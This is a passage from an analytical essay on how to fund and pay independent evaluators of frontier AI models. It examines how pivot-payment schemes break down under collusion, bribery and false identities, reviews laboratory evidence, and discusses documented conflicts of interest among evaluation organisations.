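The most concrete plan for a pool is Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). Leading companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate away from a company after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from the company in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud.

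Funders could afford the panels if stakes were as small as in the running example. At a net cost of $270,000 per decision, a $10 million contribution would cover 37 panels. If stakes were in the millions, funders would have to pay much larger fees to persuade evaluators to join.

Such a fund does well at limiting companies' influence over evaluators. A contribution tied to capital spending stays the same after a bad report, and no single company sets an evaluator's fee. Competitors also watch one another, since each would welcome a delay to a rival's release. But all of them benefit from lenient evaluators, so company representatives should not choose the panels. Under the plan, the fund's managers would take advice from industry as well as civil society, which leaves some room for companies to push for leniency. A company might also threaten to leave the fund after a delayed release, which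 would pressure evaluators much as a threat to their fees does.

The fund would also have to spend the charges it collects on something that doesn't benefit its evaluators. Suppose it instead added them to next year's fees in equal shares. If B reports 35 instead of 20, A's charge rises by 15 and B's future fee rises by 5, so B again has a reason to exaggerate, just as it did when B and C split the money directly. Using the charges to reduce the companies' contributions would avoid that problem, but would give the companies a small profit from disagreement.

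Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees the US brokerage firms that fund it. Such a body could run a pivot scheme, but it would depend on the companies whose releases it judged.

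Some critics doubt that any intermediary is enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators. He asks whether people would trust a similar chain if the companies were BP and Shell. He documents connections but not altered findings, and a donor with shares in a developer may never have tried to influence anyone. But the objection also applies to a pooled fund, since all of its money would come from the companies under evaluation. The fund's independence would depend on rules about who chooses the evaluators and whether anyone can cut their fees.

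### An insurer or a government

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to AI developers who submit to credible evaluation. An earlier example of combining insurance with inspection began after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection organisations that now certify cars and medical devices in Germany.

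An insurer that covers a developer's liability has a reason to want accurate findings, because it pays when a dangerous model causes harm. But it may prefer evaluators that exaggerate risks, both to avoid claims and to justify higher premiums. It also has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the policy limit. Under a $1 billion policy, a disaster that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be too global and systemic for ordinary insurance, and think developers would need clearer legal liability for the incentives to work.

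A government comes closest to the artificial participant in Green and Laffont's theory. It can pay evaluators from taxes and put the charges into general revenue, where $30,000 would be too small to affect anyone's incentives. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a mixed version for the United States, in which developers that opt in pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which assigns accredited auditors to each job. Assignment by a neutral body would stop a developer from replacing C with an evaluator more inclined to favor release.

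But governments have their own interests. A government that wants its national companies to lead in AI may favour release, and one facing an election may want a delay. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. An administration that could replace the people who assign evaluators could change a panel's total as easily as a developer could.

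It would help to separate funding the evaluators, assigning them, and receiving the charges. Developers could pay a levy that doesn't depend on findings, a body with fixed terms of office could assign the evaluators and set their fees years ahead, and the charges could go to the treasury. The levy would have to be compulsory, because under the Federation's opt-in version a developer that disliked a delay could stop paying, and an evaluator that expected this would include the lost fees in its stake.

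## How evaluators who coordinate defeat the payment

Honesty is a dominant strategy only for an evaluator that acts alone. Two evaluators who agree on false reports beforehand can get the decision they want and pay nothing, because removing either report alone would not change the decision.

### A free release for B and C

In the running example, honest reports of −50, +20 and +10 delay the release, and A pays 30. Suppose B and C agree to claim +60 each. The total becomes +70, so the body releases the model. To calculate B's charge, the body leaves out B's report and gets −50 + 60 = +10, which still favours release, so B is not pivotal and pays nothing. The same is true of C. B gains 20, C gains 10 and A loses 50.

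Neither evaluator could have gained by exaggerating alone, because it would have owed more than the release was worth to it. The body charges an evaluator only if its report changes the decision. When both exaggerate, neither report changes the decision on its own, so neither evaluator pays.

A coalition gets its way without paying if its claims would still outweigh the opposition's after removing any one member's claim. Two colluders must each claim more than A's 50, while three need to claim only a little over 25 each. Colluders can also block a model that the body should release. If the release is worth +50 to one evaluator and −10 to each of two others, those two can block it without paying by claiming −60 each.

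Green and Laffont give a smaller version of the same example, with stakes of −3, +1 and +1. If all three report honestly, the project is rejected. If the two supporters each claim +3, the project goes ahead and nobody pays. But if the opponent then reports −5 instead of −3, each supporter pays 2 for a project worth 1 to it.

B and C run a similar risk because they must choose their claims before they see A's report. The table shows their results if each claims +60.

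| A's report | Decision | Charge to each | B's result | C's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | Release | 0 | +20 | +10 |
| −75 | Release | 15 | +5 | −5 |
| −100 | Release | 40 | −20 | −30 |
| −130 | Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B and C lose money together only if A's report lies between −75 and −120. If they make larger claims, this range moves further below zero, but the charges within it also rise.

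B and C also have to trust each other a little. If B reports its honest +20 while C claims +60, the body still releases the model and B still gains 20, but C is now pivotal and pays 30. B gains nothing from this betrayal if A reports −50. But the betrayal protects B against a more negative report from A, so B might well do it if it is worried about one.

A can respond by exaggerating. If B and C have each claimed +60, a report of −100 doesn't stop the release, but A pays nothing and B and C pay 40 each. If B and C have been honest, reporting −100 leads to the same delay and the same charge of 30 for A as reporting −50. An evaluator that suspects collusion therefore has little to lose by inflating its own report. B and C can respond in turn by claiming +110, and then none of the three reports reveals anything about the real stakes.

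A limit on reports makes collusion safer. Suppose the body accepts only figures between −100 and +100, perhaps to keep deposits manageable. B and C can then each claim +100 without risking a charge. Even if A reports −100, removing either B's or C's report leaves a total of zero, so neither is charged. Any majority on a panel of any size can do the same, because it is still at least as large as the minority after losing one member. A coordinated majority can therefore decide the outcome without being charged, as in an ordinary majority vote.

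Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock defended the scheme in 1977 partly by arguing that coalitions can manipulate every method of group decision, including markets and majority rule. That is a fair reply to anyone who would prefer a vote, but a vote is much simpler to run, and the argument for using pivot payments instead was that they would reveal how strongly each participant felt.

### Why changing the payments does not help

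The body cannot solve this by switching to a different Groves payment. Bennett and Conn (1977), in *The group incentive properties of mechanisms for the provision of public goods*, and Green and Laffont independently, proved that no rule that always chooses the option with the highest total can make honesty a dominant strategy for every possible coalition.

To see why, suppose B and C collude and A reports zero, so that only B's and C's stakes matter. The pair should want a release exactly when their true stakes add up to more than zero, which requires the body to pay them the same combined amount whatever they report. If two sets of reports led to the same decision but one paid more, B and C would always send that one. If a release paid more than a delay, they would ask for a release even when it would hurt them slightly.

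Groves payments can't have a constant sum, for the same reason they can't balance. In the earlier proof with reports of +1 and −3, the added terms cancelled and left a difference of 2 between the cases where the reports match and those where they differ. The pair's four combined payments therefore can't all be equal. B and C can sometimes gain by lying together, whatever added terms the body chooses.

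Green and Laffont also proved that the body could not do better if it had to worry about only one size of coalition. Even if only groups of exactly four could form, no efficient rule would make honesty dominant both for individuals and for those groups. The theorem assumes that the body can't rule out any stakes in advance and doesn't know who is colluding. If it knew that B and C were a coalition, it could treat them as one evaluator with a stake of +30. With a joint claim of +120, they would then pay 50 for a release worth 30 to them, so they would do better to be honest.

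Laffont and Maskin show that a scheme resists collusion by the whole panel exactly when its payments balance. The panel as a whole and the body both want the option with the highest total, and they disagree only about the money that leaves the panel. In the running example, A could pay B and C 35 to report zero. The body would then delay the release and collect nothing. A would lose 35 instead of 50, and B and C would share 35 instead of 30. The decision would be right for the three of them, but A would have paid B and C not to lie.

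Balanced payments don't protect against smaller groups. Take the balanced scheme for choosing the length of a delay, in which A prefers 12 months, B prefers 3 and C prefers none. If B reports zero instead of 3, the delay falls from 5 months to 4. This leaves B 1.5 worse off and C 12 better off, so both gain if C pays B 5 to do it. Laffont and Maskin prove that, for continuous choices like this one, no scheme can guarantee both an efficient decision and honest reports if even one pair of participants can collude, provided that each participant's report can always affect the decision.

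### Whether more evaluators would help

Green and Laffont argued that coalitions would gain very little in a large population, such as the residents of a city deciding on a bridge, so they didn't conclude that the pivot payment was useless.

They first worked out the best lie for a coalition that can only guess at everyone else's reports: all its members should report the same figure, even if their stakes differ. In a large population, that figure is about the coalition's total stake, so B and C would each report +30. Against A's −50, the body would release the model and charge each of them 20, leaving the pair 10 worse off. B and C do better by each reporting +60 because they know roughly what A will report, while members of a large crowd wouldn't know what the others will report.

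The formula also makes it hard for people to collude without communicating, because each person has to guess how many others are exaggerating before choosing their own figure.

A coalition gains less from lying as the population grows. Its lie changes the decision only if everyone else's reports nearly cancel out, which happens less often with more participants because the total of those reports varies more widely. Green and Laffont's bound on a given coalition's gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about a hundred times as many people.

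A larger population is also more likely to contain a few people with very large stakes who could profit from colluding. Green and Laffont dealt with this by limiting coalition size. They showed that if coalitions have fewer members than the sixth root of the population, the probability that any of them can gain more than a given amount per member approaches zero as the population grows. (Their introduction mentions the square root, but their conclusion gives the sixth root.) Since organising a coalition costs something, they expected small coalitions not to form.

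This gives almost no reassurance about a panel of AI evaluators. The sixth root of 64 is 2, so the theorem doesn't cover even a pair of colluders until the panel has more than 64 members, or a group of three until it has more than 729. The panel may need to be larger still, because the theorem guarantees small gains only when the population is "sufficiently large". OpenAI named four assessors in November. At a fee of $100,000 each, a panel of 65 would cost $6.5 million per decision, if that many qualified organisations could be found.

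The theorem also assumes that people's stakes are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. That assumption is unlikely to hold for evaluators when many of them depend on the same few developers. Evaluators with a common owner might be able to coordinate without an agreement.

Green and Laffont's other reasons not to fear large coalitions are reasonable for a conspiracy of thousands of residents, but weaker for a panel of three, where two evaluators are a majority and can reach an agreement in one phone call. Their reasons were that members would be tempted to leave the lying to others, enforcing the agreement would be expensive, gross exaggeration would be easy to notice, and society could catch large coalitions by infiltrating them.

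### Paying someone else to lie

Evaluators can form more coalitions if they can pay each other. If C's stake were −10 instead of +10, C would have no reason to help B get a release. But B could pay C 15 to claim +60, and also claim +60 itself. The body would then release the model without charging either of them, and each would end up 5 ahead.

Sometimes only one evaluator has to lie. With the original stakes, A pays 30 for the delay because B and C report a total of +30. If C reports −20 instead of +10, B's and C's reports cancel out and A's charge falls to zero. C pays nothing either, since the body would have delayed the release without C's report. A could give C 15 for the false report, leaving both of them 15 better off. The decision is still correct, and only whoever receives the charges loses money.

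A bribe of this kind can also produce the wrong decision. Suppose C's stake is +40, so the true total is +10 and the body should release the model. If all three report honestly, A loses 50, and C pays 30 and gains 10 overall. But if A pays C 20 to report −20, the body delays the release and charges nobody. A then loses only 20, and C gains 20.

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, studied which payment rules prevent such deals. He considered only the simplest deals, in which one participant pays another to misreport, and he didn't require the rule to choose the best option. Even so, he found that if the list of options is finite and stakes can vary continuously, a bribe-proof rule can never let one participant's report affect another's welfare. If the range of possible stakes is also broad enough, the rule must ignore the reports and always give the same result.

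The reason is that some evaluators will be nearly indifferent between two decisions. Such an evaluator would change its report for a small sum, and anyone who cared much more about the outcome would pay it. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, reached the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. There are exceptions, though Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2015), in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, describe theirs as one of the few nontrivial ones, and it covers only a narrow set of possible values.

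Schummer assumes that the two sides trust each other to keep the deal, with the briber paying and the other party lying as promised. He presents this as the worst case for the rule's designer. It is a strong assumption for organisations that couldn't enforce such a deal in court, though evaluators who expect to meet on many panels would have a reason to keep their word. The result holds even if most of the bribe is lost in transit, which matters because organisations could disguise a bribe as a subcontract or a joint project. The parties also don't need to know each other's stakes precisely. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* finds that simple bribes defeat efficient, honest auctions even when bidders are unsure of one another's values.

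Collusion also saves a developer money. A developer that bribes C alone has to cover the pivot charge C would owe. If B exaggerates too, C owes no charge, so the developer only has to get B and C to talk to each other and doesn't have to pay anyone.

### One evaluator under two names

An evaluator that can't find a partner could try to pose as two evaluators. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002), Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara studied this problem in internet auctions, where a second identity may require only a new email address.

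In their example, an auctioneer sells two goods under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule. One bidder values each good at 7, or 14 for the pair. A rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. Bidding under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it bids 7 for one good under its own name and 7 for the other under a false one, it still wins both but pays only 5 under each name, which is the rival's 12 minus the 7 bid under the other name. Its total payment falls from 12 to 10.

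Yokoo and colleagues proved that no efficient auction of this kind can make it a dominant strategy to bid honestly under a single name. They also found that false names don't help under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule if each additional bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders there already are. Auctions of identical goods meet this condition if each bidder values every extra unit no more than the last.

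A release decision doesn't satisfy that condition. One supporter at +30 adds nothing against A's −50, because the body still delays. A second supporter at +30 raises the total to +10, which is enough for release, so the second adds more than the first. C can exploit this by registering twice and reporting +60 under each name. With A and B honest, the total is +90. Leaving out either of C's reports still gives +30, so C gets its release and pays nothing, without B helping or even knowing.

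An AI evaluator is much harder to invent than an email address, because the evaluator would need staff, access to the model and probably accreditation. But an organisation could create a subsidiary or spin off a team, and a body that wanted a larger panel might welcome the new applicant.

A mechanism that protects against coalitions can still be vulnerable to false names. Yokoo and colleagues give the example of a seller who fixes a price and picks the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. No group of bidders can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them, but one bidder can improve its chances by entering under several names.

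### Collusion in the laboratory

Students in lab experiments often don't realize that honesty is their best choice, so they might also miss a profitable way to collude. Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited*, tested this with 80 subjects at the University of Innsbruck. Each group of five had a majority of three and a minority of two, and decided on four projects in each of ten rounds. Everyone knew everyone else's values and had tables showing what each report would earn.

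Two of the projects were easy to decide, since one benefited everybody and one harmed everybody. The other two divided the group. Beta was worth −20 to each member of the majority and +40 to each member of the minority, so the group should have accepted it. Delta was worth +10 to each member of the majority and −40 to each member of the minority, so the group should have rejected it. Reports could range from −60 to +60. The three majority members could therefore block Beta by each reporting −60 and pass Delta by each reporting +60, without risking a charge.

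In half of the groups, nobody could communicate. The majority rarely discovered the collusive strategy, and only about 9% of its members' reports on Beta and Delta were at the relevant extreme. These groups chose the right set of projects in 28 of 80 decisions and the majority's favourite set in 22. Practice didn't increase collusion. Surprisingly, the minority exaggerated more than the majority and often got the outcome it wanted.

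In the other groups, members of the majority could chat with one another for up to five minutes, as could members of the minority. The chat was anonymous and agreements were not binding. These groups chose the majority's favourite set in 65 of 80 decisions and the right set in only 6. In the last three rounds, the majority got exactly what it wanted in 22 of 24 decisions. Before any charges, its favourite set was worth 60 points to the whole group, compared with 130 for the right one. In three of the eight majority chats, at least one person raised fairness to the minority, but the others soon moved on.

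The published version, *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (Feri, Gantner and colleagues, 2012), reaches the same conclusion about communication. The experiment's design made collusion easy, though. Real evaluators would not know each other's stakes exactly, and they might care more about their reputations than students in an anonymous chat do. But they would also have much longer to talk than the students' five minutes. Judging by the silent groups, a ban on contact might prevent much of the collusion, but evaluators have good reasons to compare methods and already belong to a common association.

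Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, studied collusion in a setting closer to Groves's conglomerate. They had 198 participants play divisional managers in pairs for ten rounds. Each manager privately learned how productive their division was and reported a figure to headquarters, which used the reports to divide resources between the two divisions. Under the Groves scheme, a manager earned a tenth of their own division's actual profit plus a tenth of the other division's reported profit. Under profit sharing, each manager earned a tenth of the two divisions' combined actual profit.

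This Groves payment has no pivot charge, and each manager earns more when the other exaggerates. If both divisions have a productivity of 1.8, for example, the managers earn 8.4 points each by reporting honestly and 10.2 each if both claim 2.1. But a manager whose partner claims 2.1 can earn 10.8 by being honest, so each manager, unlike B and C, gains by breaking the agreement.

Some pairs could chat anonymously before reporting. In one version of the Groves scheme with chat, each participant also had a 10% chance of being audited in each round and lost all of that round's points if the audit found a false report. The last column of the table shows how many fewer points headquarters earned per pair per round than it would have from honest reports.

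| Payment | Chat | Honest reports | Headquarters' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | No | 44% | 3.03 |
| Groves | Yes | 22% | 4.15 |
| Groves with audits | Yes | 64% | 2.04 |
| Profit sharing | No | 49% | 1.26 |
| Profit sharing | Yes | 73% | 0.63 |

When participants couldn't chat, only one of the 19 pairs under the Groves scheme clearly colluded, and most of the other false reports seem to have come from confusion or generosity. When they could chat, 73% of reports were exaggerated. Participants who had agreed to misreport did so 236 times out of 247, although they could have earned more by breaking the agreement. Cooperation didn't collapse even in the last round, when participants had no future cooperation to protect. Arnold and colleagues had expected it to fade, and its persistence weakens the hope that colluding evaluators would soon betray one another.

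Audits made honest reports much more common, but managers who still agreed to lie kept their agreements 94% of the time. The loss shown for the version with audits excludes their cost. Headquarters could also check a manager's productivity exactly, whereas nobody can audit an evaluator's stake with the same confidence.

Under profit sharing, chat helped headquarters. If managers exaggerated by different amounts, resources went to the wrong division and the managers' own pay fell, so they used the chat to coordinate and were usually honest. Headquarters lost significantly less with profit sharing and chat than with any version of the Groves scheme. Without chat, the difference between the two schemes was not statistically significant. But profit sharing requires a profit that headquarters can measure, and when a release is delayed, there is no record of the harm this prevented.

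## Evaluators with a common funder, owner or client

An evaluator that cares how much another evaluator pays may have a reason to misreport even if the two haven't agreed to lie, and this can undermine the pivot payment. Critics of AI evaluation often say that evaluators share a stake in a developer's success, but a shared stake can take several forms, and some of them don't give evaluators a reason to misreport.

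### Similar stakes, separate accounts

Suppose B and C both do business with the developer, so a release is worth +20 to one and +10 to the other, but neither cares how the other does. B's result then depends only on the decision and its own charge, as the proof assumes, so honesty is still its dominant strategy. B may be able to guess C's stake from its own, but its best report is the same whatever C reports.

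The developer can still sway the decision. If it doubled its business with both B and C, their stakes would rise to +40 and +20. The total would go from −20 to +10, and the body would release the model. B would pay 30 and C would pay 10. All three reports would still be honest. A common client creates an ordinary conflict of interest that affects several evaluators at once.

### The same public concern, counted twice

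Some evaluators care about people outside the panel. Suppose a release would also speed up medical research, which is worth 15 to the public, and B and C each value that benefit as if it were their own. Their stakes become +35 and +25. With A at −50, the total is +10 and the body releases the model. If the benefit were counted only once, the total would be −5 and the body would delay the release.

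Nobody gains by lying here either. B pays 25 and C pays 15, and each ends up 10 better off than with a delay. Whether the decision is wrong depends on whose welfare the body is trying to serve. B and C would each give up 15 for the benefit, so the total is correct for the panel, but the public gets the benefit only once.

The body can't easily correct for this. If it asks B to leave public benefits out, B still does best by reporting +35, because the release is worth that much to B. If the body deducts 15 from B's report, B should report +50.

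### Caring about another evaluator's money

The proof fails when one evaluator's welfare depends partly on how much money another has. Suppose A's stake is −25, while B's and C's are still +20 and +10. The total is +5, so the body rightly releases the model. B pays 15 and C pays 5.

If B reports 25 instead of 20, the decision is the same and B still pays 15, because A's and C's reports set its charge. But A's and B's reports now cancel out, so C's report no longer imposes a net loss on the others and C pays nothing. B has saved C 5 at no cost to itself, and C can do the same for B. If B and C have the same owner, each has a reason to do this even if they have never spoken.

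| B's report | C's report | B pays | C pays | Joint gain of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

In these cases the decision is correct and only the recipient of the charges loses, but a false report can also lead to the wrong decision. If A's stake is −35, the true total is −5 and the body should delay. But if B claims 35, the release goes ahead. B pays 25 for a release worth 20 to it, a loss of 5, while C gains 10 and pays nothing. B will do this if it values a dollar of C's at more than fifty cents.

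B also loses the simplicity that made the pivot payment attractive, because its best report now depends on A's, which it has to guess. Suppose B values C's money exactly as its own and C reports honestly. If A reports −39, B does best by claiming at least 39. If A reports −45, any claim above 35 costs the pair money.

Common ownership is the clearest case, but a common donor could have the same effect. Suppose a donor reimburses its grantees' charges from a fixed sum for evaluators. A charge of 5 on C then leaves 5 less for everyone else. If B would have received half of that, it gains 2.5 by reporting 25. A donor that fixes each grant in advance and never reimburses charges doesn't create this incentive.

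### Ties among evaluators in 2026

Organisations that evaluate frontier models have many connections with one another and with developers. Most of these are public because the organisations or their staff disclosed them. The connections may give evaluators a stake in the results, but none shows that evaluators have coordinated their findings.

The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. Bak-Coleman finds that members share donors, board members and former employers, many of them connected to effective altruism. This movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and has spent heavily on AI safety. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. METR and Transluce are two of OpenAI's four assessors. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, previously advised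 OpenAI on policy and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters.

People also move between developers and evaluators. Bak-Coleman notes that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated that model. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

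METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR staff would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if the rules for financial auditors applied to them.

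Gyges also examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR separated from. It also funded a programme at the research institute RAND that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that RAND and its funder understood from the start where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

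These ties would affect a pivot scheme in different ways. The hope of a job with a developer gives an evaluator a stake of its own, which it can report honestly. A donor that picks organisations worried about the same danger is likely to cause a public concern to be double counted. A marriage or close friendship could make someone care about another person's money, but that person usually works at a developer, not at another evaluator. Sharing an office creates no stake, but makes it easier to talk. None of these ties puts two evaluators under one owner, which would be the most damaging arrangement.

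### The evaluators' replies

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers. Gyges counts these as income because the companies sell tokens, but doesn't suggest that METR would resell them. The tokens come from several competing developers, which should weaken any one company's influence over METR. The ban on employees' donations doesn't address Gyges's main complaint, which is about investors who give through foundations.

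On the marriage, a METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to testing their models. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at a developer would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems in the models.

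Apollo Research takes payment from the parties it works for and asks for market rates, on the grounds that evaluators should be fairly paid. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars Apollo from accepting other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation from that evaluation. The policy deals well with shareholdings, but Apollo presumably still wants future business from its clients, as any paid evaluator would.

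### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

The Forum's members tried to address conflicts of interest in AEF-1, the standard they published in December 2025. It bars developers from controlling the evaluators that assess them, and it requires evaluators to disclose any equity that the developer's competitors hold in them. SecureBio, which follows the standard, does not let developers redact unfavourable findings. When it withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

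Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. Several let evaluators leave ties undisclosed, such as a recent job with the developer or a donor's stake in an AI company. An evaluator partly owned by a competitor of the developer must disclose this but doesn't have to step aside. For example, if Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, Goodfire could assess OpenAI under AEF-1 as long as it disclosed the shares. This would be true even if Anthropic controlled Goodfire, because the standard bans control only by the developer under evaluation.

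Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about families and friends. In his invented example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and sets up an evaluator with money from their father, the company's main investor. The sister then offers her brother a well-paid job while he is evaluating her company. He says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose conflicts might, if the evaluator took it seriously.

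METR disclosed a team member's job talks with Anthropic, although the checklist's question about employment didn't require it. In its policy, METR asks staff to write down a potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after reading it. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole network of donors and evaluators and doubts that the network would pass. METR designed the test for particular staff on particular assessments, so METR and Bak-Coleman can reach different answers without either being careless.

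The more serious gap for a pivot scheme is that the provisions Bak-Coleman discusses concern an evaluator's ties to developers. A body calculating pivot charges would also need to know about ties between the evaluators on a panel. It should ask each evaluator whether it would gain if another evaluator paid less or got the decision it wanted. An evaluator could gain in these ways even if it passed every check on its ties to the developer.

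### Shared reasons to raise an alarm

Connections between evaluators can lead them to favour delay, although critics usually worry that such connections will make them too kind to developers. METR's mission is to provide evidence that helps the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and many of its donors presumably support it because they fear such mistakes. If the danger seemed remote, organisations like METR might find it harder to raise money. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, while others attack evaluators for their links to effective altruism, which is better known for warning about AI than for promoting it.

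Suppose A and a fourth evaluator, D, are nonprofits with no business interest in the release, but each counts the same public harm of 30 as its own loss. B and C gain 25 and 20. The total is −15, so the body delays the release. If the harm were counted only once, the total would be +15. A and D each pay 15 for their honest objections.

The body may still have been right to withhold the model. The public isn't on the panel, so harm to the public enters the total only through evaluators who care about it. If neither A nor D cared, the total would leave that harm out. If the harm were $30 million, two nonprofits reporting $30,000 each would still greatly understate it. A public concern should be counted once, at its full size, but how many times it is counted depends on who chose the panel.

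A tie can also favour release on one panel and delay on another. An evaluator whose donors own shares in Anthropic might have a reason to welcome a new Anthropic model and to find fault with a new OpenAI one. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work. Hugging Face is itself an AI company, so its business might gain or lose from another company's delay. A body therefore can't correct for ties by marking down every connected evaluator's support for release, since some will have reasons to favour delay.

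### Treating a known group as one participant

Green and Laffont give a direct remedy when evaluators act together. If the body knows which group each evaluator belongs to, it can treat each group as a single participant and apply the ordinary rule.

In the running example, with A back at −50, a merged B and C would have to pay 50 to force a release, 20 more than the release is worth to them.

The remedy also removes B's reason to protect C from a charge, because B and C submit one report and B has no separate report to manipulate on C's behalf. If A reports −25 and B and C together report +30, the body releases the model and B and C jointly pay 25.

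Their owner, however, would rather keep the connection secret. With A at −25, the merged evaluator ends up 5 ahead. If the body thought B and C were unrelated, together they would end up 10 ahead by being honest and 30 ahead by each claiming 25. Disclosing the tie therefore costs the owner as much as $25,000 on one small decision. Because the pivot payment doesn't reward disclosure, the body would have to find groups by other means, such as ownership records, audits and penalties for concealment. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, and a body could require that of every evaluator on a panel.

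### Mistakes in drawing the groups

Identifying only some of the evaluators that share an owner may be no better than identifying none. Suppose B, C and D have the same owner, but the body knows only about B and C. The merged pair claims +60 and D claims +60. Each claim alone outweighs A's −50, so the body releases the model and nobody pays.

Merging evaluators that are really separate causes a different failure. Suppose the body treats A and B as one participant because they share a donor. It adds their reports together and splits any charge equally between them. If everyone reports honestly, A and B's combined report is −30 and C's is +10, so the body delays. A and B share a charge of 10, so B pays 5 for a delay it didn't want.

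B can do much better by claiming +60. The combined report becomes +10, the total becomes +20, and the body releases the model. It charges A and B nothing, because C's report alone would have led to the same decision. B gains 20 and A loses 50. If the body had kept them separate, B would have paid 40 for that lie. B avoids this payment because the body charges a merged pair only for harm to other evaluators, which leaves out B's harm to A.

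Letting A and B agree on a joint report wouldn't necessarily help. A wants a delay and B wants a release, so they would need a way to settle what release is worth to the two of them, which is the problem the pivot payment was meant to solve.

Green and Laffont's remedy also requires every evaluator to belong to exactly one group, but real ties overlap. If A and B have a common donor while B and C have a common investor, the body can't put B in both groups. If it merges all three, only one participant remains. That participant never pays anything, because there are no others for it to harm, and whoever writes its report makes the decision. Many evaluators have donors or former colleagues in common, so a body that merged every connected pair could easily end up with a single participant.

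A common donor is therefore a poor reason to merge two evaluators unless it also makes one care about the other's results. When their stakes are similar but separate, honesty is already each evaluator's best choice, and merging them can change that. The decision depends on how much one evaluator values a dollar in the other's account, but share registers and lists of former employers don't record this.

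## Rules that resist collusion, and what they give up

A body that doesn't know which evaluators are working together can't treat them as one participant, so it needs a rule that resists collusion among any of the evaluators. Such rules exist, but some ignore how much each evaluator stands to gain or lose, and others make honesty the best choice only if the rest of the panel is honest too.

### Why the safest rule is a vote

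*Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) shows that, among rules that treat all participants alike, only voting rules keep both individuals and coalitions honest whatever the participants believe about one another. Under these rules, everyone must pay the same amount, which can depend only on the decision. The decision can depend only on how many participants are for it and how many are against.

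In the running example, C can spare A its charge of 30 by reporting −20, without changing the delay or paying anything itself. A and C therefore have a reason to collude even if no money passes between them. To prevent this, the body has to make sure that C's report never changes A's payment unless it also changes the decision.

The same must be true of every pair. Suppose we lower the reports one at a time to the lowest possible figure. The body delays throughout, so nobody's payment changes. At the end all the reports are identical, so a rule that treats everyone alike must charge everyone the same. The payments must therefore have been equal at the start too. Raising the reports one at a time shows that payments are also equal when the body releases.

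Once everyone pays the same, the size of a stake can't affect the decision either. Suppose the body delayed the release when the reports were −50, +20 and +10 but allowed it when they were −50, +60 and +60. B and C would each claim +60 whenever they wanted a release, since the lie would cost them nothing. So the body has to treat both cases as two evaluators in favour and one against.

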